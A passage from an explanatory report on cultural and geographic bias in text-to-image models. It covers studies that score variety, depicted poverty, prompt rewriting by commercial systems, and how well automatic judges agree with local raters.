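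These scores depend heavily on the photographs used for comparison. The researchers repeated the test with DollarStreet, whose photographers sought out poor and remote places. Naming the region had lowered most models' scores against GeoDE, but it raised them for Africa against DollarStreet. The scores rose because the pictures, which were as stereotyped as before, looked more like a collection with more low-income homes. Auditors can also test only what someone has photographed. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024), a follow-up, was again limited to 27 objects in GeoDE's six regions.

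### How GeoDiv scores variety

In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to answer questions about each generated picture, so they needed no reference photographs. They generated 160,000 pictures with prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria", 250 for each combination of model, country and object. The study covered 16 countries and ten objects: backyards, bags, cars, chairs, cooking pots, dogs, houses, plates of food, shopfronts and stoves. Of the four open models tested, three were versions of Stable Diffusion and the fourth was FLUX.1-dev, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024.

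The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the affluence of each scene from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury) and the upkeep of the object from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent). The two ratings can differ. For example, a Nigerian clay pot on muddy ground got 1 for affluence and 4 for upkeep. Gemini also answered multiple-choice questions about the background and the object, such as whether a roof was flat or sloped. The researchers had used five language models to generate the questions about objects and a sixth to merge them into one list. To reduce guessing, they first had Gemini check that the feature was visible, and they included "none of the above" as an answer.

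They then calculated how widely the answers to each question were spread across a set of pictures:

variety score = (exp(H) − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. H is the sum of each answer's share of the pictures times the natural logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. Exp(H) is a Hill number, here the effective number of different answers. The rest of the formula rescales this number to run from 0 to 1, so that questions with two answers and questions with ten are comparable.

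The question about roads has four possible answers: paved road, dirt or gravel road, natural ground, and tiled surface. Suppose 77% of the pictures in a set show gravel and 23% show paving. H is then about 0.54 and exp(H) is about 1.71, so the set contains the equivalent of 1.71 kinds of road surface. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives a score of 0.24. The score would be 0 if every picture showed gravel and 1 if each surface appeared in a quarter of the pictures.

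Hill numbers come in several versions, so readers need to know which one an audit uses. The earlier example of 90 churches and 10 mosques came to about 1.2 kinds of building in a version that gives more weight to common kinds. The GeoDiv version gives them less weight and would produce about 1.4.

Neither version accounts for how similar two kinds are. An ordinary Hill number treats two churches as no more alike than a church and an opera house, so Liu and colleagues also used a corrected version in their study of pictures of Vienna, which counts similar things as less than fully distinct. They found that newer OpenAI models did not always show more varied landmarks. If half the pictures in a set showed gravel and half showed bare earth, and someone judged these surfaces to be 50% alike, the corrected number would be 1.33 instead of 2. The GeoDiv scores have no such correction.

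A score of 1 is also not something to aim for. One question asks whether a car is a convertible or has a fixed roof, and a score of 1 would require half of all cars to be convertibles. Some answer lists are incomplete. The list for house colour offers white, yellow, brown, beige and grey, which leaves out the blue and pink houses of many Indian and Mexican towns. Gemini answered "none of the above" in only 2.6% of cases, so the gaps probably had little effect on the results for these pictures.

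### Poor countries and bare ground

Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked the poorest, averaging 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for upkeep. Those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53 and 4.30. The answers about backgrounds and objects partly explain the ratings. A dirt or gravel road appeared in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria, while a paved road appeared in 85% of those in the United States. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, British and American stoves had several burners, while Indian, Nigerian and Egyptian stoves had a single burner. In the same model's pictures, 99% of Egyptian houses were made of stone.

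Nigeria is poorer than Japan, so some gap in the affluence shown is realistic, but Basu, Singh and colleagues do not estimate how large it should be. As with the portraits, realism does not explain why the pictures varied so little within each country. Affluence scored only 0.36 for variety on average, and India and Japan varied least on affluence and upkeep together. The models could draw a wider range. When the researchers' prompts specified different levels of wealth in India, Indian raters saw far more variety.

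The models also placed household objects outdoors. In Stable Diffusion 2.1's images, about 99% of chairs and 99% of cooking pots were outside, compared with 12% and 4% in the GeoDE photographs. FLUX.1 did this much less. Hall and colleagues had noticed something similar with dogs and bags when a prompt named a region. An outdoor scene probably identifies a country better than a kitchen does, which would fit the earlier inference that guidance favours whatever makes a place recognisable. The outdoor settings may also make some countries look poorer, since a cooking pot on bare earth suggests poverty in a way that one on a hob would not.

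India had the lowest average score across the four kinds of variety (object, background, affluence and upkeep), at 0.34. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were just above it at 0.36 to 0.37, and Egypt had the highest at 0.41. These gaps are small, but chance is unlikely to explain India's position. When the researchers generated a new set of pictures of one object in one country, the overall score typically changed by about 0.02, and each country's average combines 40 such sets. A different choice of ten objects could still change the order.

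### Polished and alike

Results varied more between the four models than between the countries. The table gives Basu, Singh and colleagues' results for variety and their ratings of Nigerian houses.

| Model | Object variety | Background variety | Average of all four variety scores | Nigerian houses: affluence (1–5) | Nigerian houses: upkeep (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
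| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 2.18 | 3.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 | Not given | Not given |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4.15 | 4.99 |

FLUX.1 removed most of the visible poverty, but it did so by making everything look new. Across all objects and countries, its pictures averaged 3.82 for affluence and 4.73 for upkeep, against 2.41 and 3.23 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its houses in India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States were all large, with several storeys, porches and neat lawns, much like those in an expensive Western suburb. The variety score for upkeep fell to 0.15. Someone who asked for a house in Nigeria would get a suburban villa from FLUX.1 and a run-down rural house from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and neither model would show the range of houses that Nigerians live in.

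Some of the old pattern remained in the more polished images. FLUX.1 usually put cars on paved roads, but not in Nigeria or Egypt. It drew lit shopfronts for every country except Nigeria.

FLUX.1 would do very well in an audit that only counted poor-looking houses. Hall and colleagues' 2023 explanation, extra training on attractive pictures, would fit this result well, because people seldom find worn and dirty things attractive. The GeoDiv data can't confirm it, since the four models also differ in size, design and training data.

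The country results confirm that poverty bias and sameness are separate faults. Pictures of India and pictures of Japan both lacked variety, but India looked poor and Japan looked rich. Pictures of Colombia looked poor, yet they were the second most varied. In an extreme case, Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of Indonesian cars scored 0.85 for object variety, far above the 0.49 for real photographs, because they showed so many types and colours of car. But many of the cars were old or falling apart, and the pictures averaged only 1.9 for affluence, a problem that a developer checking only the variety score would have missed.

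The researchers suggest that models produce less varied pictures of richer countries. Their evidence is a correlation of about −0.28 between variety and income per head, which could easily arise by chance with only 16 countries. *Culture in Action* (2025) reports the opposite for pictures of social activities, such as eating, concerts and celebrations. All the models in that study, including the newer Qwen-Image, produced more faithful and more varied pictures of countries in the Global North.

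The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The GeoDiv score rises when answers are spread more evenly, whether or not the pictures match the real country. Coverage in *DIG In*, which was also lower for Africa, rises only when the generated pictures resemble more of the real ones. The subject of the pictures probably matters as well. Pictures of people doing activities also show clothing, and the study of exoticism in 13 countries found that the same costume often appeared across different activities.

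### Generated pictures beside real ones

Basu, Singh and colleagues asked the same questions about the real photographs in GeoDE. These scored 0.60 for object variety, compared with an average of 0.44 for the generated pictures, and 0.42 for background variety, compared with 0.31. The difference was largest for upkeep, at 0.61 compared with 0.34, so the models left out much of the ordinary wear that real things have. Variety in affluence was about the same in both sets. Since real photographs score well below 1, they are a more sensible benchmark than a perfectly even split.

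The GeoDE photographs in the comparison include none from India, the country with the least varied generated pictures, and none from the United States. The study of training captions described earlier helps a little because it included real pictures of both countries. Basu and colleagues found that web photographs were on average 2.7 times as varied as Stable Diffusion 1.3's pictures of the same things in the same countries, though they used a different measure, an effective number calculated from how alike the pictures are. They suggest that some of the gap arose because the generated pictures were often close-ups.

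In a side experiment, Gemini also rated the objects in real photographs as less typical of their countries than those in generated pictures. On a scale from 1 (could be anywhere) to 5 (deeply rooted in the country's culture), real photographs averaged 1.87, FLUX.1's pictures 2.66 and Stable Diffusion 2.1's 3.28. Gemini's ratings agreed only weakly with people's, so the researchers limited the comparison to the six countries where agreement was best. One of these was India, for which they had no real photographs, so the averages may not cover the same countries. If the result holds, generators exaggerate national character even in everyday objects such as bags and chairs.

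### How far to trust the judge

All of these figures depend on Gemini answering questions about the pictures roughly as a person would. To check its answers about objects and backgrounds, the researchers asked three people 240 questions, each about one picture, and took the majority answer. Gemini's answer matched the majority's 86% of the time. This is about as good as could be expected, since any two of the people agreed on 87% of the questions about objects and 80% of those about backgrounds.

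People from 14 of the countries each rated 40 pictures of their own country for affluence and upkeep. The researchers compared how these people and Gemini ranked the pictures, using a scale on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The averages were 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for upkeep. Agreement on affluence was especially close for India (0.89) and Colombia (0.88). Agreement was lowest for upkeep in Britain (0.37). No Nigerians rated pictures, so nobody checked Gemini's ratings for Nigeria, one of the three countries that came out poorest.

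This check also leaves the main result open to doubt, because it tests only the order of pictures within a country. If Gemini had rated every Indian picture a full point too low, the correlation would be just as high. The gap between 2.31 and 3.53, however, depends on the scores themselves. Comparing Gemini's average for each country with the local raters' average would help, although people in Delhi and London may not mean the same thing by "moderate affluence". A better test would have raters from several countries score one mixed set of pictures.

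Gemini's errors can also inflate the variety scores. Suppose every house in a set has a chimney and Gemini gets 15% of them wrong. The true score for that yes-or-no question is 0, but the formula gives 0.53. Gemini's mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, since some questions are much easier than others, but the exact scores are still not very reliable.

Comparisons between models are safer, except those involving Stable Diffusion 2.1, which drew many distorted objects. Gemini could not identify the type of cooktop in 36% of that model's stove pictures. It may have given scattered answers about distorted pictures that passed this check, which would look like variety. Some of the apparent decline in variety between 2022 and 2024 may therefore be due to newer models drawing more clearly. Real photographs scored higher still, which poor drawing can't explain.

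The choice of scoring model mattered less than the wording of the prompts. Scores from Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, had an average correlation of 0.83 with Gemini's, though two models trained on similar data could share biases. In a small test with three objects and four countries, the researchers reworded the prompts, changing "a photo of a chair in Egypt", for example, to "a chair located in Egypt". Stable Diffusion 2.1's scores kept much the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two wordings, but the correlation for FLUX.1 was only 0.45.

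The choice of models is a bigger limitation, because the newest dates from 2024 and the study included none of the commercial systems from OpenAI or Google. The sameness of the images, at least, has probably persisted in newer models. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) reports that recent generators tend to give similar compositions for the same prompt, and links this to the first denoising steps, which determine the layout. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) shows that changing the sampling process can increase variety in FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image.

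There is less evidence on poverty. FLUX.1 shows that most of the dust and rust can disappear from a model's images within a couple of years, so the ratings for India and Nigeria may already be out of date for the most widely used products. The researchers have published their questions and code, and estimate that a complete assessment costs about $68 per 250 pictures. At that rate, scoring one new generator on all ten objects and 16 countries would cost roughly $11,000.

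## The hidden rewriting of prompts

Anyone who runs the four models in the GeoDiv audit controls the exact text the models receive, but in commercial products, prompt revision can turn a two-word request into a hundred-word paragraph. When Urman and colleagues sent DALL·E 3 the prompt "a family", its language model expanded it into a description of a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. For "an opposition politician in Australia", it added the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. An auditor who saw only the picture would probably attribute the koala to the image model rather than the language model.

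Developers add this step on purpose. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which documents the version of DALL·E 3 on Microsoft's cloud, lists the aims of rewriting as safety, higher quality and more diverse images. The aim of diversity would explain the picnic. Researchers have also rewritten prompts to counter bias, as in Peinl's *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025).

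Companies differ in how much they let outsiders control or see the rewriting. Microsoft's customers could not turn it off. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that developers using Imagen could, but warns that the pictures may get worse without it. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, the language model revises prompts automatically and developers can read the result. xAI, which makes Grok, stopped returning its revised prompts around March 2026, so Urman and colleagues had to leave it out.

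### What the audit collected

The researchers wrote 280 short descriptions of everyday situations, such as a lawyer, a party or a person doing sports. They submitted each one once in English without naming a country, and 31 more times with a country named, in a language people use there. For instance, they submitted "a lawyer in Finland" in both Finnish and Swedish. They call the resulting 8,960 prompts WORLDVIEW. India, in English and Hindi, is the only South Asian country included, so the audit can't show whether rewriting puts Indian clothes on Bangladeshis. Cameroon is the only country in sub-Saharan Africa.

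The researchers collected DALL·E 3's revised prompts in January 2025, Imagen 4's in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5's in April 2026. OpenAI let them choose which language model rewrote the prompts for GPT Image 1.5, and they chose GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to save money. A larger model might write better prompts.

The political refusals mentioned earlier came mainly from DALL·E 3. Its refusal rate for political prompts reached 72% for China and 50% for Russia, and stayed below 17% for the English-speaking settings. GPT Image 1.5 also refused some prompts, but without a large skew. DALL·E 3 produced no image for only 152 of the 8,960 prompts, so the gaps have little effect on the overall scores.

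The study appeared in September 2026, but its results describe how three outgoing systems rewrote prompts, so newer systems need to be tested separately. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI scheduled DALL·E 3's removal from its developer service for May 12, 2026, and it later set December 1 for GPT Image 1.5. Firebase told developers in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that every Imagen model would shut down as early as August 17.

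### Markedness and flattening

In linguistics, the unmarked form of a word is the one speakers treat as normal ("actor"), and the marked form carries something extra ("actress"). Urman and colleagues apply the idea to whole prompts. They compare the revised text for "a lawyer in Finland" with the revised text for "a lawyer":

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity of the two revised prompts

A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and their cosine similarity measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. A score of 0 means naming the country made no measurable difference.

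Some difference is appropriate, since a user who names Finland presumably wants to see Finland. Language models' output also varies from run to run, so two revisions of the same prompt would not match exactly. Running the revision twice on every prompt that names no country would show how much of a low score comes from this variation.

The second score, flattening, concerns whether a country keeps getting the same few words whatever the topic. The researchers first removed names of countries, cities and languages. They then looked for distinctive words, meaning words that are common in one setting's prompts and rare in the others'. Term prevalence is the share of a setting's vocabulary that is distinctive. Term spread is the share of its prompts that contain its ten most distinctive words, which seems to mean at least one of the ten. Flattening is the mean of the two:

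flattening = (term prevalence + term spread) / 2

Suppose 18% of the vocabulary in the Swiss prompts is distinctive, and 86% of the prompts contain words such as "alpine", "snow" and "chalet". The score would be (0.18 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.52. Both percentages are invented, but they fall within the study's reported ranges for the Swiss and Nordic settings.

Averaging the two parts is questionable. Suppose the revised prompts for another country use its ten most common words in only half the cases but include a much wider range of local words, so that 54% of the words are distinctive. That country would also score 0.52, although its prompts are far less repetitive than the Swiss ones. Term spread alone is closer to what most people would call flattening. The researchers do plot the two parts separately, and the order of the settings changes only moderately when they alter the cut-offs.

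### Finland is further from the default than Egypt

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by Britain, at 0.24 to 0.35, and then Germany. Middle Eastern and North African settings were among the most marked, but Finland, prompted in Finnish, scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3. Judging by the study's rank correlations, any two systems would put a randomly chosen pair of settings in the same order about 80% of the time.

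Distance from an English-speaking default fits the results better than a division between the West and the rest, which can't explain Finland. The fit is still loose, because Germany was less marked than Australia even though the German prompts were in German.

Language also complicates the ranking. The American, British and baseline prompts started in English, while the Finnish and Arabic ones were translated. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 translated everything into English, but GPT Image 1.5 left some revised prompts in the original language, and the researchers translated those with software. Translated text tends to have its own vocabulary, which could raise markedness without adding stereotypes. Germany's low score suggests that translation is not the main cause. The clearest test would be to compare India prompted in English with India prompted in Hindi, and the researchers already have the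 data.

The flattening scores depart even further from the expected pattern, as the Swiss and Nordic settings scored highest. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system, and Finland prompted in Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. China's revised prompts had many distinctive words, but these mostly appeared where the topic called for them. The table lists the four most distinctive words in the revised prompts for five settings.

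| Setting and prompt language | DALL·E 3 | Imagen 4 | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas | pyramid, palm, arab, desert |
| India, English | kurta, chai, saree, rickshaw | kurta, rickshaw, auto, sari | kurta, sari, marigold, rangoli |
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern | pine, nordic, snow, birch | nordic, snowy, winter, snow |
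| Switzerland, German | alps, chalet, alpine, snow | alps, chalet, snow, alpine | alps, alpine, mountain, snow |
| United States, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead |

Urman and colleagues conclude that the revised prompts conflate present-day Egypt with the age of the pharaohs. One example supports this conclusion well. Asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, DALL·E 3 produced a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. But the pyramids are the only ancient item near the top of all three lists. Imagen 4's words include koshary, a cheap and popular dish of rice, lentils and pasta, and feluccas, sailing boats still used on the Nile. These choices are tourist-friendly but not pharaonic. The same goes for Mexico, where sombreros rank high for DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 but are not in GPT Image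 1.5's top ten.

Some of the distinctive words describe a neighbouring country's culture. Imagen 4's words for Switzerland include "lederhosen" and "dirndl", the traditional dress of Bavaria and Austria. Bangladeshi participants noticed the same kind of substitution when generated saris had Indian patterns, but here it happens between rich European countries.

Text can have a high flattening score without being insulting, and the Swiss evaluators mentioned earlier did not find their country's stereotypes demeaning. "Snow" in a Finnish advertising office is silly and repetitive. "Desert" in every Saudi scene may do more damage because it fits the Orientalist tradition. Neither score distinguishes between these cases.

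### Does the added text change the picture?

Urman and colleagues tested whether stereotypes in revised prompts affect the images, since an image model might produce the same stereotypes from the original prompts. They gave the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's revisions to two open models that don't rewrite prompts, Flux 2 Dev and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). A vision-language model described every picture, and the researchers analysed the descriptions in the same way as the prompts. They used only the United States, Britain, Australia and India, all prompted in English, so translation couldn't affect the results.

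| Flattening score of the pictures | SDXL, original prompts | SDXL, revised prompts | Flux 2, original prompts | Flux 2, revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Britain | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

A mean of two shares can't exceed 1, so these scores are probably sums of prevalence and spread. They shouldn't be compared with the text scores. The rise from original to revised prompts is still meaningful because the image model and the situation stayed the same, so the extra text must have caused it.

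But Britain alone accounts for about half of the increase in SDXL and four-fifths of it in Flux 2. The share of Flux 2's British pictures whose descriptions mention a Union Jack rose from about 12% to 40%, and the share mentioning rain rose from none to 9%. In Australia, mentions of desert rose from none to 14%. India barely changed. The researchers suggest that it was already near the ceiling, but Britain reached 1.29, so there was room above 1.03.

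Revision did change the content of the Indian pictures. Without it, Flux 2's pictures already featured the bindi (a mark on the forehead), the dhoti (a cloth wrapped around the waist and legs) and curry. With revision, the distinctive words became marigold, rangoli (patterns made on the ground with coloured powder), diyas (small oil lamps) and the Taj Mahal. For SDXL, the new words were marigold, auto, rickshaw, cricket and Marathi. The image model and the rewriting therefore contribute different elements to the depiction of India, and Flux 2's revised pictures emphasise Hindu festivals and the Taj Mahal.

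Prompt revision also cut the share of SDXL's Indian pictures with an unpaved surface from 6.7% to zero, and the share with doorways from about 20% to 6%. The rewriting apparently put garlands and rickshaws in place of some of the poor-looking streets that other auditors had criticized. An auditor concerned with depictions of poverty would consider this progress, but one concerned with exoticism might consider it a step backward.

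The evidence for individual Indian words is thin. The study lists 26 statistically significant increases across the two models, of which 22 concern Britain or Australia, three the United States and only one India: the kurta, a long loose shirt, which went from 8% to 17% of Flux 2's pictures. Marigold, rangoli and the Taj Mahal entered the list of most distinctive words but are not among the significant increases. The researchers' filter removed some landmarks, including the Eiffel Tower and the Matterhorn, but kept the Taj Mahal, so the lists are not entirely comparable between countries.

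The study clearly shows that GPT Image 1.5's revised prompts stereotype non-Western countries, but its evidence that rewriting changes the images is strongest for Britain and Australia. The image models may already draw non-Western countries so stereotypically that the extra text makes less difference. The Indian result would fit this explanation, but India is the only non-Western country in the main test.

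### Weak points in the causal test

The researchers also report that revision raised the markedness of the pictures. That result is harder to interpret, because they compared pictures from both revised and unrevised prompts with a baseline of pictures from unrevised prompts that named no country. Revised prompts usually add details of lighting, clothing and illustration style, which move a picture away from that baseline even when they have nothing to do with culture. With Flux 2, American pictures shifted by 0.08 and Indian ones by 0.03, which looks more like a general effect of detail than a cultural one. Comparing pictures from revised prompts with a baseline that was also made from revised prompts would remove this problem, and the researchers had already generated those baseline pictures.

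A vision-language model can also add its own bias when it describes pictures. It may write "kurta" for an Indian man's loose shirt when a person would write "shirt". Using the same model on both sets of pictures cancels much of this bias, but the descriptions of Flux 2's revised pictures were typically seven words longer, which gave distinctive words slightly more chances to appear. The researchers informally checked 150 descriptions by hand and found no invented cultural details.

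They added a smaller test on Switzerland to see whether the effect extends beyond English-speaking settings. Translating the prompts into German, French or Italian changed the pictures mostly in ways unrelated to culture, with words like "billboard" and "stovetop". Revising the English prompt brought in fondue and lederhosen. So rewriting has an effect separate from that of language, at least for one of the most flattened countries in the audit. Egypt or Saudi Arabia would have been a better choice for a claim about non-Western settings.

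Rewriting also doesn't explain everything in the commercial systems' own pictures. The researchers compared the 20 most distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures with the 20 most distinctive in the revised prompts. On average, the lists shared 46% of their words for Imagen 4, 44% for DALL·E 3 and 33% for GPT Image 1.5. The rest presumably came from the image model, or from words in the prompts that fell just outside the top 20.

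*Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in models that don't produce a readable rewritten prompt. In Qwen-Image and similar systems, a language model processes the user's words together with a fixed set of instructions, called a system prompt, and passes its internal numbers straight to the image generator. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the numbers for neutral prompts such as "a botanist" became less strongly associated with one gender. The researchers also converted the numbers back into text, and the people described in that text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time.

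That figure would be more informative alongside the rate expected by chance, since two sources that both favour men will often agree. The study covers gender, age, ethnicity and appearance but doesn't compare countries. Still, it gives a second reason to think assumptions can enter before the image is generated, and it means publishing revised prompts would not expose all of them.

### Why Vienna seems to contradict this

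Liu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They asked several OpenAI models for an image of Vienna, 30 times each, and found that the revised prompts mentioned a wider variety of landmarks than the pictures showed. They recorded the first landmark named in each revised prompt and the landmark in the foreground of each picture.

Their session-by-session lists allow the variety to be recalculated by hand. Of DALL·E 3's 30 pictures, 22 showed St Stephen's Cathedral, four the City Hall and one the State Opera, while three had no recognisable Viennese landmark. The Hill number that gives more weight to common kinds is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Among the 27 pictures with a landmark, the shares are 22/27, 4/27 and 1/27. Their squares add up to 0.69, which gives 1.46 landmarks. The table shows the same calculation for the revised prompts and for GPT-4o.

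| 30 sessions each | St Stephen's | Danube | Other landmarks | None | Effective number of landmarks | Without the Danube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, revised prompts | 18 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| DALL·E 3, pictures | 22 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4o, revised prompts | 18 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.28 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o, pictures | 21 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

The prompts are more varied than the pictures only if the Danube is counted. Thirteen prompts name it as their first landmark, but no picture was counted as showing it, because a river in a picture could be anywhere. Without the Danube, the pictures are more varied than the prompts in both systems. The finding is uncertain until someone makes the proper correction, which is to use the next landmark named in those 13 prompts and might restore some of the difference.

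A more convincing pattern in the same lists is that the five revised prompts that named no landmark all produced pictures showing St Stephen's Cathedral. The image model evidently has its own default for Vienna when the prompt names no landmark, much as Flux 2 drew bindis without being prompted to.

Rewriting may even have increased the variety of the pictures. When Liu and colleagues sent the prompt directly to GPT Image 1, 29 of the 30 pictures showed the cathedral. When GPT-4o rewrote the prompt first, the number fell to 21. However, GPT-4o may have passed some of its prompts to the smaller GPT Image 1 Mini, which showed the cathedral 19 times when used directly. The researchers did not know which model had drawn each picture, so they could not tell whether rewriting caused the drop.

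Even if the Vienna result holds up, it doesn't conflict with the larger audit, because the two studies measure different kinds of repetition. Liu and colleagues repeated one request and counted how often the answer changed, while Urman and colleagues made 280 different requests about each country and checked whether the same words kept appearing. A language model could name a new landmark every time someone asks for Vienna and still put snow into every Austrian scene. DALL·E 3's most distinctive words for Austria were "alps", "alpine", "snow" and "lederhosen", which don't describe Vienna particularly well.

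The requests also differ in whether they call for a landmark. The cathedral is a reasonable, if predictable, choice for an image of Vienna, but a request for a picture of an Australian politician doesn't call for the Opera House. Running each of the 280 situations 30 times for a single city would measure both kinds of repetition together. It would also show whether a more varied list of landmarks just gives the language model more unwanted scenery to add.

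## Local ratings compared with automatic scores

Developers can't ask people in many countries to check every picture from a new model, so they rely heavily on automatic scores to compare models, pick the best of several pictures and tune a model before release. A cultural error that doesn't lower the score will pass through all of these stages, and if it raises the score, tuning will make the error more common.

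In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users choose between pictures from two models, and used it to tune the open model FLUX.2-dev. The reward model's score kept rising, but the actual quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell. They therefore added checklists of what each prompt asks for, which a vision-language model checks against the picture. The checklists help with missing objects, but one drawn from the words "Hindu wedding" may not mention the sacred fire.

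Automatic scores can also reflect their makers' tastes. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) tested the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which estimates how attractive people would find a picture, on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and none showed African, Islamic, Oceanian or Native American art. None showed Greek or Roman art either, so part of the gap probably reflects a preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that reward models trained on human votes favour attractive faces. *CultureScore* (2026) found that the video model with the best visual quality score came last when local people judged cultural faithfulness.

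### Ratings from ten countries

For *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had people in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa rate 3,637 generated pictures, collecting 10,911 ratings. They based their prompts on the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource that explains migrants' customs to Australians. GPT-4o turned its passages on family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates into scenes of fewer than 15 words. For example, a passage about showing respect to Indian elders became "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple". Three people from each country then voted on whether they could observe each scene there and whether it matched their values, which left 983 prompts.

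The researchers requested one picture per prompt from each of four models: FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Google's Imagen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Image. Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mostly because they involved children. Three people rated each picture. Raters had to be nationals who were born in the country, had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there, although raters for China could live elsewhere.

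Raters gave each picture 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the prompt. If they gave less than 1, they had to explain what was wrong and whether the picture failed a stated expectation, which the prompt names, or an unstated one, which people who know the culture would have anyway. For "People offering flowers to Saraswati statue", the stated expectations are the people, the flowers and the statue, while the unstated ones include a suitable shrine and the goddess's veena.

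Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. They blamed only stated elements for 50.3% of these imperfect ratings, only unstated elements for 31.2%, and both for 17.9%. The paper's headline figures of 68% for stated failures and 49% for unstated ones are therefore shares of the imperfect ratings, equal to about 30% and 22% of all ratings.

Some of these failures are not cultural, although Nayak and colleagues describe them that way. German raters marked down a picture of friends hugging in a café partly because they could hardly see a hug. Failures to show what the prompt left unstated are better evidence about culture, and their share varied by country. About two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned elements stated in the prompt, compared with about half in India and a third in Japan and Iran.

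GPT-Image matched the prompts best, with an average score of 0.85, followed by Imagen 3 at 0.79, Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 0.66 and FLUX.1 at 0.63. GPT-Image's errors were split about evenly between elements stated in the prompt and elements left unstated, while the two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, mostly got stated elements wrong. Perhaps unstated details become the main problem once a model follows instructions well.

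One picture per prompt could be unrepresentative, so the researchers generated four pictures with FLUX.1 for each of 20 prompts from India, Poland and China that had already drawn complaints. For every prompt, at least three of the four pictures repeated the original fault. When the prompt asked for visitors removing their shoes before entering a Hindu temple, people kept their shoes on in all four pictures.

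### Three pictures that an automatic judge approved

Nayak and colleagues compared the raters' comments with those from VIEScore, a method in which a vision-language model, here GPT-4o, scores a picture and explains the score. One prompt asked for a Japanese family celebrating New Year at home with osechi-ryori, an assortment of festive dishes. The raters objected that the family had white faces, held their chopsticks strangely and were eating something more like sushi. GPT-4o described the osechi-ryori as prominent and the scene as authentic.

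Another prompt asked for devotees lighting candles at a Jain temple during the festival of Paryushana. The picture had no candles, and the festival's name was engraved inside the temple, which a rater said would not happen. GPT-4o counted the engraving as evidence that the picture matched the festival. The third picture was supposed to show the Aparecida shrine in Brazil. A human rater complained that it showed a generic Catholic church, but GPT-4o rated it a close match to the shrine.

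In each case, GPT-4o accepted a rough match as the specific thing. Across the benchmark, its explanations scored 2.19 out of 5 for how well they covered the raters' concerns. Four language models, including GPT-4o itself, assigned these scores, though the researchers checked 100 of them by hand.

### How closely the scores follow local ratings

Researchers usually test an automatic score by how closely its ranking of pictures correlates with people's, where 1 is a perfect match. In the CulturalFrames test, UnifiedReward, an open reward model, and VIEScore came closest to people's ratings of how well pictures matched their prompts, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.30. The raters' correlation with one another was only 0.38.

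Single raters are noisy, and averaging several of them cancels some of the noise. If two single local raters correlate at 0.38, another local rater should correlate at about 0.50 with the average of three. An automatic score compared with such averages should therefore be judged against 0.50. Judging the two scores against 0.38 makes them look almost as good as a person.

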